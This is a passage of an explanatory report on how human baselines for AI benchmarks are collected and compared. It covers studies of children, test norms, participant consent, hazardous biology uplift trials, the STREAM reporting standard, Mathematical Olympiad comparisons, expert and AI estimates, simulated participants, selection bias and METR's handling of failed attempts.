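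| Study | Children | Ages | Where they took part | What the researchers report about agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (LEVANTE-bench) | 1,547 | 5 to 12 | Schools in Colombia, a laboratory in Canada, homes in Germany | They refer to an earlier paper for details of data collection |
| Chen and colleagues (BabyVision) | 80 | 3, 6, 10 and 12 | A single school population | Permission from the school and parents, and the children's assent |
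| Stevenson and colleagues (Amsterdam) | 44 | 7 to 9 | One Dutch Montessori school | Approval by the university's ethics board |
| Wang and colleagues (KidVis) | 3 | 6 to 7 | The main text does not say | The main text does not say |

The last column covers only what the researchers reported. Stevenson and colleagues give the date and reference number of their approval but do not describe how parents gave permission, although the board would normally have considered this. Chen and colleagues describe the agreements in one sentence, which covers most of what a reader would want to know.

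The ChildBench abstract reports that 5-year-olds scored 96% but doesn't say how many children were tested. The benchmark has 5,346 questions. At ten seconds each, one child would need almost 15 hours to answer them all, so the score presumably comes from a sample of the questions or from children who shared them. The abstract compares the children's score with 52.01% for the best 7-billion-parameter model after extra training. Because that model is small, the 44-point difference is not the gap between children and the strongest AI.

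### Three children and 80 children

The KidVis score of 95.32 comes from three children. That is enough to show that some 6- and 7-year-olds can do the tasks, and their 28-point lead over GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to which three the researchers happened to recruit. But Wang and colleagues call the result a "rigorous physiological upper bound", and three children are too few to establish an upper bound or even a typical score. If the three were children of researchers, for example, they might be well above average.

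The published averages are consistent with three children each answering all 500 questions. At 30 seconds per question, that would be more than four hours of testing per child, presumably over several days. Dividing the same 1,500 answers among 30 children would have cut this to about 25 minutes each, but would have required asking 30 families instead of three, which is probably why small studies of children test a few children for a long time.

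In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues gave 20 of their 388 questions to 20 children in each of four age groups, who had one 45-minute class period to answer them. At that pace, a child would need more than 19 class periods to complete the full benchmark. The headline human score of 94.1 therefore comes from 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, who answered all 388 questions.

The abstract gives a score of 49.7 for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and describes it as behind 6-year-olds and far behind the adults' 94.1. Both scores come from the full benchmark, but the comparison with 6-year-olds comes from the 20-question pilot, where the model trailed by about 20 points. Each pilot question is worth five points, so the gap is about four questions, and a different choice of 20 questions could have changed it noticeably. The children also came from one school population, and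 Chen and colleagues warn that results may differ elsewhere.

### How the sample changes the children's score

Parents who agree to a study tend to have the time to read the consent form and a good opinion of research. They may also be better off and better educated than parents who don't agree. Suppose a school has 100 children and the parents of 60 sign the form. Those 60 children average 75% on a set of timetable questions, and the other 40 would have averaged 65%, so the average for the whole school would have been 71%. A model that scores 73% is below the average for the children tested but above the average for the school.

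Some researchers reduce this problem with an opt-out form, which includes a child unless the parent objects. This brings in more families, but it counts parents who never read the letter as having consented. It may be acceptable for a harmless test that doesn't record names, where the law and the board allow it. Stevenson and colleagues included every child from the participating classrooms, which avoids selection within a class but not selection by families who choose a Montessori school. Schools also decide whether to take part. LEVANTE, the research network behind LEVANTE-bench, says that its Colombian study appealed to schools interested in improvement.

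Studies can lose data from children who don't sit still. The chatbot study measured brain activity with sensors on the head and had to exclude five of its 23 children from that analysis, partly because they moved too much. Ordinary tests lose fewer children. Stevenson and colleagues excluded two of their 44 children for not finishing, and 5% of the remaining children's answers were blank. With blanks counted as wrong, the children got 66% right overall, and leaving the blanks out would raise this to about 69%. It isn't obvious which figure is right, since a blank can mean that a child was stuck, bored, or unsure how to use the tablet.

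Parents can raise a child's score by helping. The German children in LEVANTE-bench took the tests at home, where a parent may have been nearby. *MANBench* required guardians to supervise minors, which protects the child but also puts an adult who may know the answer beside her. Most parents would not cheat on purpose, but they can help unintentionally by stressing the important word when they read a question aloud, or by asking "are you sure?" after a wrong answer. The paperwork team could seat the parent behind the child, and test a few children at school on the same questions to see whether the home scores are higher.

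Instructions can favour either the children or the models. The Amsterdam researchers took care to speak the instructions to the children, demonstrate the screen, and call the unfamiliar alphabets "secret code" letters. But the school does not use tablets or computers at that age, so the children had to cope with a new device as well as a new puzzle. The models received a worked example that the people did not. The researchers also tried five ways of wording the questions on the models and reported results for the best one, but they did not do this for the children.

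The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's score. When Tan and colleagues varied the prompt for one very small model, its vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84%. They then used a single simple prompt for all models, which seems fair, but they were still adjusting a test that another team had designed for children.

The adults in the Amsterdam study also had an advantage over the children. The researchers required the adults to have finished secondary school, to have no language disorders, and to have an approval rating of at least 95% on Prolific. The researchers could not screen the children for language disorders, because Dutch schools generally haven't assessed children for these by that age. Some of the difference between adults and children may therefore come from this screening.

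### What "like a 7-year-old" leaves out

In educational testing, an age equivalent is the age at which the typical child gets a particular score. If 7-year-olds average 60% on the timetable test, 8-year-olds 66% and 9-year-olds 72%, a model that scores 66% has an age equivalent of 8. Age equivalents are easy to understand, but they don't show how much children of the same age differ. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, the model would score higher than about a third of the 9-year-olds and lower than about a third of the 7-year-olds.

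Real groups of children vary at least this much. In the Amsterdam study, people and models solved letter puzzles such as "if a b changes to a c, what does g h change to?" They answered five questions with the Latin alphabet, then five with Greek letters, then five with an invented alphabet of symbols.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
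| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The standard deviation of the children's scores on symbols was 30 points. If those scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4o would have outperformed about a quarter of the children, despite scoring 19 points below their average. Some of the spread is luck, because with five questions a single slip lowers a score by 20 points.

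The University of Amsterdam publicized the result as children easily defeating AI, scoring 67% to AI's 34%. The 34% matches the four models' average on symbols. On the ordinary alphabet, they averaged 73%, 11 points ahead of the children. The study's main finding is that the children did as well with unfamiliar symbols as with letters they knew, while the models from 2024 did much worse. This finding does not depend much on how able these particular children were, because it compares each child's scores across alphabets.

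Models' abilities are too uneven for a single age to describe them. In LEVANTE-bench, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly, while every model did little better than guessing at recognising rotated shapes. Even within mathematics, children did better than models at addition and worse at fractions, relative to each group's own average. A team that uses an age should therefore attach it to one task and say what share of that age group the model outperformed.

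A group of "6- to 7-year-olds" can include a child who has just turned 6 and one who is almost 8. That gap of nearly two years is a large part of a young child's life. With only three children, the average score could shift by several points depending on their exact ages.

### Test norms instead of new children

Publishers of intelligence tests have already tested large samples of children. They publish the results as norms, which are tables that convert a raw score into a position among children of the same age. A team that used these tables would not need to recruit children.

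*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses official test norms instead of recruiting children. Its benchmark, ChildAgentEval, tests whether a model can behave like a child of a chosen age, which might be useful in a tutor. It has ten web-based tasks modelled on the fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, from 2003. Shen and colleagues argue that psychologists normally compare a child with the official norms and do not recruit a small control group each time. That is true, and the norms are based on far more children than most AI researchers could test.

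A norm table is valid only for the questions used to produce it. The Wechsler items are protected, so Shen and colleagues wrote new tasks and then applied the official tables to the scores. If the new vocabulary task is easier than the original, the tables will overstate every model's ability relative to children.

The results suggest that the tables do not suit the model. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to act as a 7-year-old, its working-memory score was 5.33 standard deviations above the average for that age. That equals 180 on the usual scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while full-scale IQ on the original test stops at 160. A model that can reread a string of digits also does not remember it as a child does. Shen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe their memory limits as an approximation.

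When told to act as a 7-year-old, GPT-5.4 got 53% of the available points, equivalent to an IQ of about 131. When told to act as a 16-year-old, it got 52%, equivalent to an IQ of about 103. The model's behaviour had hardly changed, but its IQ equivalent fell because its score was compared with those of older children.

To use norms properly, a team could license the original test and give it to the model in as nearly the original form as possible, but LEVANTE notes that the "gold standard" tools in child research require costly licences. Alternatively, the team could give both the original test and its own new one to a group of children and work out how the scores correspond, but it would then have to recruit children after all. Norms also go out of date as schooling and test scores change, and those for the 2003 test are more than 20 years old.

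### Sharing one large dataset

A better way to reduce the burden on children is to test them once and let many researchers use the answers. LEVANTE's tests, which exist in English, Spanish and German, became adaptive after an initial period to avoid boredom and frustration. The data release used for LEVANTE-bench contains 309,108 answers, or about 200 per child. Tan and colleagues compared 22 models with these children, and another team could add more models without testing more children.

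The gain in quality is at least as important. A single team with a few weeks and a small budget will end up with three children or one school. A network can afford trained staff, proper permission and checks on whether the questions measure what they should. It can also control access, as LEVANTE does by requiring researchers to accept a data use agreement before they use its data. *DEVBENCH* instead pooled older datasets from several laboratories and had to replace some of the original pictures because of licence restrictions. For those questions, the models saw different images from the ones the children had seen.

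Still, every study that uses the same dataset inherits its biases. About two thirds of the LEVANTE-bench children were in Colombia, and each of the three countries tested children in a different setting (school, laboratory or home), so researchers cannot separate the effect of country from the effect of setting. LEVANTE says that comparing countries is not a valid use of its data. Language also complicates comparisons with AI, because Tan and colleagues' main results come from models tested in English, while most of the children were in a Spanish-speaking country. This difference hardly affects tasks such as recognizing a rotated shape, but it can affect vocabulary tasks, since a word that is common in one language may be rare in the other.

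The most serious limit is that models may have trained on published test questions. LEVANTE's test items are on GitHub, and Tan and colleagues accept that this may have happened with some recent models. They do not consider it critical, because they are mainly interested in patterns of mistakes. But it would be critical to a claim that a model has reached the level of a 10-year-old, since the children had not seen the answers.

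Permission can also become outdated when data is used in new ways. A parent who agreed in 2025 to research on how children learn may not have expected her son's answers to serve as a target for AI companies. LEVANTE licenses its data and tests for non-commercial use, which gives some protection, but a network that expects such comparisons should describe them on the permission form. The form should also say whether the child can withdraw his own answers once he is older.

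A network could deal with question leaks by keeping some questions private and replacing those it publishes. It would need new children to answer the new questions, but not many from any one family or school. If 300 children a year each answered ten new questions at the end of an ordinary session, the network would have 30 answers to each of 100 new questions, and each child would spend perhaps five extra minutes.

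## When people cannot be tested, and what is used instead

A benchmark may be too distressing or dangerous to give to people, or may take more of their time than anyone will pay for. The evaluation team can then use a milder version of the test, accept a smaller and less typical group, or compare its model with something other than new human scores.

### Disturbing material

Suppose the paperwork team wants to add 20 letters from illegal moneylenders, some of which threaten the borrower's children. This is reasonable, because debt advisers see such letters. But the letters may frighten a participant who owes money to an illegal lender, and £15 an hour is not enough to compensate for that.

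The usual protections are simple. The team should warn people before they accept, in specific terms ("letters that threaten violence against children", not "sensitive content"). It should let anyone skip a letter or stop and still receive full pay, and give everyone the number of a support service at the end. It can also show each person five letters instead of 20, which reduces what each person sees but requires four times as many people.

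Screening is more awkward, because asking "Has a lender ever threatened you?" collects sensitive information about people who will then be turned away, and may upset them. It is kinder to describe the letters and let people opt out without giving a reason.

All of these protections change who stays in the comparison group, as telling people about the AI comparison can. Here, many of those who leave may have experience with such lenders and might have understood the letters better than anyone else, in which case the human score will be too low. They might also have done worse than the others. The team has no good way to find out, since it should not press them to continue.

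The team could instead cut the worst lines from the letters. It would then have to give the model the same edited letters, or the people and the model would be taking different tests.

### Hazardous knowledge and laboratory work

In dangerous biology or chemistry, a test that teaches participants how to make something harmful also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and the team cannot take the knowledge back. The participants' informed consent does not solve this, so researchers limit what participants see, check who they are, and replace dangerous materials with safer ones.

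Because of these limits, researchers tend to recruit people they already know. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 biology novices on questions relevant to misuse. Only ten did the written and multiple-choice tasks, over two months, and most of those who did the written tasks were staff working in person for hourly pay. Staff are easier to supervise than strangers on a platform, but less free to refuse. Some participants had also evaluated language models before, so they were novices in biology but not in AI.

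McCaslin and colleagues interviewed researchers who had run similar studies. Some warned that employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than the people a study is meant to represent, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of a terrorist's traits matter.

Physical laboratory work adds the risk of injury. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public study of this kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The internet-only group is in effect a human baseline, although the study did not compare it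 with a model working alone.

An independent review board approved the study. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training before handling any materials. They worked with a stand-in virus. They could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had worked, but they would not get the bonus for finishing. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results, which an ordinary ethics board is not set up to judge.

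The protections and the timetable affected who took part and what they did. Participants had to be adults who were free for four hours every weekday from late June to late August, and 81% were undergraduates. Even so, 25 of the 153 dropped out early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues did not have participants obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, so success in the study does not show that someone could do the whole job alone. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that a harmless substitute may not behave like the dangerous thing it replaces.

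The average participant attended 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours for the group. Paying participants the paperwork team's rate of £15 an hour would cost about £340,000, before staff, equipment or bonuses. Few developers will spend that much on every new model, even when the work is safe.

### What STREAM requires

The STREAM standard covers reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. It lets developers omit a human baseline if they give a reason and offer readers another point of comparison. For each item, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for including the details.

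| Item | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people tested | Their number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated them, and how long they actually took |
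| If there is no human baseline, the reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as an estimated cost |
| If there is no human baseline, the replacement | Another way to interpret the score | Why the replacement is valid, and its main uncertainties |

McCaslin and colleagues expect that a good reason for not testing people will usually be that the test is infeasible or uninformative. Cost, the law or safety can make a test infeasible. A test can be uninformative because the task is trivial for people or because weaker models already score far above experts. Their sample text for the legal case describes an invented developer whose questions fall under export controls. The developer could recruit only "US persons" and would have to wait 6 to 12 months for approval in each technical area.

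One replacement is an expert panel that decides in advance which scores would be worrying. In one sample, eight biosecurity experts agree after three rounds of discussion that scores above 65% are highly concerning. A threshold like this can be more useful to a safety team than a human average because it is about danger. But it is the panel's opinion, so the developer should not describe a model that scores above it as better than experts.

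Developers of less advanced models can use a stronger model as the comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks acceptable compared with the last one while absolute ability keeps rising.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria addresses participants' consent or ethics review. McCaslin and colleagues do recommend ethics review and an expert advisory board, but in an appendix on studies of people using AI, which the scoring does not cover. A developer could therefore get full marks for its human baseline without saying how it protected participants.

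### What developers have reported

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the standard to assess the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. They found that at least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, and no report met the other seven. They showed their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

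All three reports used versions of the same test of practical virology knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts, while Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Google DeepMind's comparison showed that the new model was better than the old ones, but not whether any of them was as good as a virologist.

Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Nobody had to test a single extra person to learn this, so cost does not explain the omission. (Google DeepMind did better on another item: of the three reports, only its gave confidence intervals for the virology test.)

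Three reports from one season can't show what the industry does now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's results on biological tests with those of 12 other open models, using three runs per model on each automated benchmark. This is a sensible way to check whether releasing Beam adds to what people can already download. It does not show how Beam compares with a trained biologist, and the warning about ratcheting applies to this kind of comparison.

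### Four substitutes

Developers and researchers who want a human figure without testing new people have four main options:

| Substitute | Source of the figure | Main risk of error | Whose consent matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam and contest records | People who took the test for another purpose | Entrants may be far from typical | The entrants, and the parents of younger ones |
| Estimates | Experts, forecasters or AI models | Nobody did the task | Only the people who make the estimates |
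| Older human scores | Participants in an earlier study | The questions or conditions may not match | The earlier participants, who may have agreed to something else |
| Simulated people | An AI model told to answer as a person would | The model's own strengths and weaknesses affect the answers | Anyone whose personal data the simulation uses |

### The Mathematical Olympiad as a yardstick

The best-known contest record used in AI evaluation comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school students. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, contestants must be under about 20, and each country sends up to six. They have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum score of 42. Contestants may not bring books, calculators or computers.

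These scores are excellent human data in some ways. The contestants are highly motivated, invigilators watch them, and trained graders mark every answer to an agreed scheme. No benchmark team could easily afford the same. But the contestants are among the best young mathematicians in the world, so their scores don't show how the average teenager would perform, and they are not professional mathematicians. The organisers also generally refuse requests for extra time or a computer to write on, which may lower the scores of some disabled contestants.

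A gold medal is a relative standard, so the score needed to win one changes from year to year. The rules limit medals to about half of the contestants and divide them into gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in 12 should win gold. A "gold-medal" model has therefore matched a small, top-scoring fraction of an already selected group.

In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at a top maths contest for students. *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that 641 students from 112 countries competed, and that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. The uncertainty was mostly about the models, which is unusual for a comparison with people.

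The timing of AI companies' announcements caused more trouble than the scores. *IMO 2025* (2025), an account by one of the contest's graders, reports that one AI company announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At a dinner for the contestants, employees of another company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. The grader who wrote the account thought the students deserved more than an hour of undivided attention.

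The programmer Simon Willison collected the companies' statements, which differ on what the organisers had asked for. Google said that it had waited for permission and that the IMO's own graders had marked its solutions. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had waited until after the award ceremony, as an IMO board member had asked, and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. OpenAI does not seem to have been an official participant. Brown's account is compatible with the grader's complaint, because an announcement made after the ceremony could still overshadow it.

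By 2026 there was an official procedure for testing AI models on the problems from a top maths contest. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models both got full marks. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam and had to return solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human help and the organisers graded the solutions.

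Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores of 42. Once several models and students have the same perfect score, the contest can't show which of them is better. The organisers control only the official results. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four AI systems himself and reported that each scored 42.

### Did the contestants have a say?

Under the IMO's regulations, participants consent to having their names and photographs published on its website. A contestant can ask for her results to be anonymised, but only through her country's contact and at least two years after her last contest. Someone who first competes at 14 and last at 18 would have to wait until she is 20.

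Students who agree to appear on a contest's results page have not thereby agreed to be compared with AI. Their team leaders sit on the jury, which votes on contest matters, and stand in for their parents during the event. The leaders could speak for the students, but a leader's vote is a weak substitute for asking the students themselves.

It is hard to say how much this matters. Nobody can be identified from a claim that a model reached the gold-medal score, and many contestants were probably pleased to be part of the story. But if an article discusses the few students with perfect scores, anyone can look up their names. Some of them are minors, and they entered to do mathematics. Withdrawing would also achieve little, since removing one name from the website does not change the score needed for gold.

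At a July 2025 meeting of the committee that runs the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI, 2025), one member described an "immense backlash" at the IMO. People had complained about a lack of transparency and advance notice, and had wanted the emphasis to stay on the children's performances. Yet the IOI had invited AI companies to compete on site, an idea that had come up in talks about sponsorship. Other IOI minutes list AI contests among new ideas for raising revenue and broadening the event's reach. Organisers who need sponsors have a reason to agree to comparisons that their contestants might not want, so someone without that interest should represent the contestants.

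The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has a more careful policy. Under its rules for AI entrants (IOAI, 2026), only the organisers will state any comparison with people, and only "in bounded form". Companies receive a percentile and a certificate. This should prevent the most exaggerated claims, though it still leaves the decision with the organisers. A contest could also ask entrants on its registration form whether they are happy for their named results to be used in comparisons with AI.

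### How wrong can an estimate be?

Estimates avoid most problems of consent because nobody takes the test. Their accuracy is harder to establish, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory study allows a rare check because, before the results were known, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted how many participants would complete the three central tasks.

| Group | Forecast | Planning assumption | Measured |
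|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 18.8% | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| AI models and internet | 27.0% | 40.4% | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The 12% forecast for people without AI was nearly double the result, but chance could explain the gap, since there were only five successes and the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 15%. The forecast for people with AI was about five times the result, which chance can't plausibly explain. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but it made no detectable difference.

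The researchers' own planning assumptions were even further off. As a result, 153 people gave up much of their summer for a study that was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. Yet far more people than expected kept cells alive, a task that supposedly depends on learning from a mentor. Because the errors went in both directions, a team can't correct for expert optimism by lowering every estimate by the same amount.

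AI models can also estimate how long people would take. WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its developer wanted to express models' results as time horizons, as METR does, but could not afford to pay people. Instead, the developer asked four AI models to guess how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI help, would take to reach five different scores on each task. The models received a detailed description of the imagined researcher, including the hardware and the number of attempts allowed. Their guesses sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

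The developer also guessed the times for three of the 17 tasks before looking at the four models' guesses. The developer's guesses were about a third of the models' for the easiest score and about an eighth for the hardest. This suggests that the models' guesses were too high, at least for the hardest scores, where a person with weeks to spare might find a shortcut. It does not prove that they were, because the comparison relies on one person's guesses and no researcher has been timed on the tasks.

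The choice of estimate greatly affects the result for any single model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours based on the AI guesses, but dividing that by three to eight gives roughly 5 to 13 hours. A company could therefore report either a full working week or about a day without running the model again.

As with METR's data, the rate of progress is more robust. If every human time were too long by the same factor, correcting the times would shrink all the horizons by the same proportion and leave their doubling time unchanged. Here the factor is larger for the hardest scores, which the better models reach more often, so the correction shrinks those models' horizons more and lengthens the doubling time, but only from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

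METR's estimates for 21 of its tasks at least drew on trial runs and similar tasks that people had done. WeirdML could cheaply get similar human data by timing a few people on its shortest tasks. If they took a third of the predicted time, that result would give readers a reason to distrust the predictions for longer tasks too.

### Reusing older human scores

If researchers collected a human dataset before chatbots became widespread, its participants almost certainly worked without them, an advantage that is becoming rare. Reusing an older dataset also spares new people the burden of a test that others have already taken.

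When human scores are reused from an earlier study, the old test may differ from the new one in ways that are easy to miss. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the Gemini chart, the experts' virology scores came from a harder version of the test than the model took. The experts had to pick out every correct statement in a list, while the model had to choose a single correct answer. Reed and colleagues noted the mismatch under their chart, as anyone reusing such scores should.

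The question format can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one, though the two question sets also differed slightly. The single-answer version also did not show o3's progress over OpenAI's earlier model o1, which scored 59% on that version too but only 35% on the harder one.

A team that finds an old human score should therefore give its model the same test, in the same format, before comparing the scores. This is usually easy because the model, unlike the original participants, can be tested again. It is not always possible, because papers often leave out the test conditions, as Kang and colleagues found in their audit.

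Whether consent covers the reuse of existing data depends on what the earlier participants agreed to. Someone who answered biology questions for a study of education may not mind if another team compares the group's average with a model's score. She has more reason to object if the team publishes her individual answers or trains a model on them. Whether the reuse needs ethics review depends partly on whether the data identify her, but a team can ask the original researchers what the consent form said even when no rule requires it to.

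### Can a model stand in for people?

The cheapest substitute is to tell a language model to answer as a person would. The paperwork team could describe 100 imaginary adults of different ages and levels of schooling and get all their answers within minutes, without tiring or paying anyone.

Suppose these simulated adults average 86% on the paperwork test and real adults average 80%. A new model that scores 83% is below the simulated average but above the real one. The team could not detect the six-point error from the simulated answers alone, and would have to do the human testing it had hoped to avoid.

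The errors are also likely to be largest where the comparison is most interesting. In Stanford HAI's figures, people read analog clocks correctly about 90% of the time and the best model about 50%. If that model were used to simulate an average adult, it would presumably still misread about half of the clocks. The simulated human score would then be near 50%, and the 40-point human advantage would disappear from the results.

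To simulate people on questions it can answer easily, a model has to get some wrong on purpose, and they have to be the ones that people would get wrong. Models have not been good at this. GPT-5.4, for example, scored almost the same whether Shen and colleagues told it to act as a 7-year-old or a 16-year-old. Using a different company's model for the simulation would not help much either, because the team would then be comparing two models and labeling one of them as human.

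Validating a simulation against human behavior still requires human participants, and *General Social Agents* needed thousands. It also covered only choices in simple games, and a model that predicts how generous people will be in a game may still be poor at predicting which bus timetables confuse them.

Simulated answers can still extend an existing human baseline. If people had answered a random 400 of the 500 paperwork questions, and the simulated adults scored six points too high on those, the team could subtract six points from the simulated score on the other 100. It should report the result as a prediction, with a margin of error. This correction relies on the answers people gave to the 400 questions, so it can't be made for a hazardous test that nobody is allowed to take.

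Simulating an imaginary adult requires no one's consent, but some simulations imitate real people, using their interviews or past answers. The simulation can then answer questions that the real person never saw and might have refused. Suppose a participant in the paperwork study skipped the moneylenders' letters because they frightened her. If the team gave her other answers to a model and had it respond to the letters in her place, the team would be overriding a choice it had promised to respect. A consent form that covers "research use" of her answers is too vague to permit this, so the team should ask her separately.

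## How recruitment limits shift the human score

Testing real people avoids the errors of simulating them but introduces others. Some get smaller as the group grows. The paperwork team's standard error, for example, falls from 4.8 points with three people to 1.3 with 100. Others stay the same however many people the team tests, because they depend on who takes part, which attempts count, and which tasks and people the team chooses for the comparison.

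### Selection bias

Suppose half the adults in a country would score 60% on the paperwork test and the other half 80%, so the true average is 70%. People in the lower-scoring half have a 10% chance of accepting an invitation, and people in the higher-scoring half have a 30% chance, perhaps because people who are good at forms mind them less. If the team invites 1,000 adults at random, it gets about 50 people from the first half and 150 from the second. Their average is 75%, five percentage points above the true average.

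To write this as a formula, let y be a person's score and p that person's chance of taking part. In a large study, the participants' average is the average of p × y divided by the average of p. The covariance of p and y is the average of p × y minus the average of p times the average of y. Subtracting the true average from the participants' average therefore gives:

Selection bias = covariance of p and y / average of p

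In the example, the average of p × y is (0.1 × 60 + 0.3 × 80) / 2, or 15. The product of the two averages is 0.2 × 70, or 14. The covariance is 1, and dividing it by 0.2 gives the five points.

The formula does not include the number of people tested, so inviting 10,000 adults instead of 1,000 would leave the average at 75%. The 95% margin of error would shrink from about 1.2 points to 0.4, which would make the team more confident in the same wrong answer. Doubling everyone's chance of taking part, to 20% in the lower-scoring half and 60% in the higher-scoring half, would not change the average either, but doubling it only in the lower-scoring half would reduce the average to 72%. Extra recruitment money is therefore best spent on people who are less likely to take part.

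The bias also equals the share of people who do not take part multiplied by the gap between the participants' average score and everyone else's. Here, the 80% who do not take part would have averaged 68.75%, which is 6.25 points below the participants, so the bias is 80% of 6.25, or five points. When a study uses 100 crowdworkers to represent a whole country, almost everyone is a non-participant, so the bias is nearly the whole gap.

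The chance p covers every stage at which the team can lose someone. A person has to hear about the study, accept the terms, finish, pass the attention checks and not withdraw her answers. A limit at any of these stages biases the average only if it affects high and low scorers differently.

Recruitment limits can also lower the human score. Suppose half of all debt advisers are busy and would score 85%, while the rest would score 75%. If the busy advisers have a 2% chance of taking part and the others have a 6% chance, the participants average 77.5%, below the true average of 80%. A similar bias may affect measurements of working time. In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the professionals it timed.

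Weighting can correct the bias if the team knows what separates the groups. If the lower-scoring half of the public had all left school early, the team could average each group separately and give the two averages equal weight, which would bring the result back to 70%. This works only if the early leavers who took part resemble those who didn't. The team can't weight for something it never measured, such as how people feel about AI.

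### Timing only the people who finish

Unsuccessful attempts cause a similar problem when an evaluation measures time. Suppose five advisers try to write the same repayment plan. Two finish, in 2 and 4 hours, and the other three stop after 8 hours without finishing. It is then unclear how long the task takes.

METR's method takes the geometric mean of the successful times only, which here is the square root of 2 × 4, or about 2.8 hours. If the team instead counts each of the other three advisers as taking at least 8 hours, the geometric mean is the fifth root of 2 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 8, or at least 5.3 hours. The median of all five times is at least 8 hours, because only two advisers finished.

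A model that can do tasks of this difficulty therefore gets credit for about 3 hours of human work under one rule and more than 5 hours under the other. Testing 500 advisers instead of five would not remove this difference if the same share failed.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), an earlier version of METR's time-horizon paper, gives two reasons for leaving out failed human attempts. First, estimating how the chance of success grows with time would take far more attempts at every task. Second, many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models. Some lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others gave up, perhaps because of boredom, interruptions or the bonus scheme.

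The second reason justifies leaving out some failures. If one of the three advisers had stopped because her child was ill, her attempt would reveal little about the task. Leaving it out gives a figure of at least 4.8 hours. But an adviser who spent 8 hours stuck on a court letter has shown that the task is hard, and a model might get stuck there too.

Kwa and colleagues expect the filter, which drops failed attempts, to understate task lengths and therefore models' abilities. They expect the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. The paper gives the number of longer attempts as both 558 and 454, of which 286 succeeded, so the filter removed between 37% and 49% of them.

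The usual remedy is survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine that treat the time spent on an unfinished attempt as a minimum for how long the task takes. METR agrees in its note that this would lengthen the estimated task times. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Including the stopping times in the average would understate how long the task takes. If the three unsuccessful advisers had each given up after an hour, the geometric mean of all five times would be 1.5 hours, which is less than either successful adviser needed. Survival analysis avoids this by treating an hour as the least time the three would have needed. However, it usually assumes that people who stop early would have done about as well as those who carry on, whereas people who give up are probably struggling.

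METR's times also contain errors in the other direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Noise of this size tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since some rank among the longest only because the people who did them were unusually slow. One correction for this would reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

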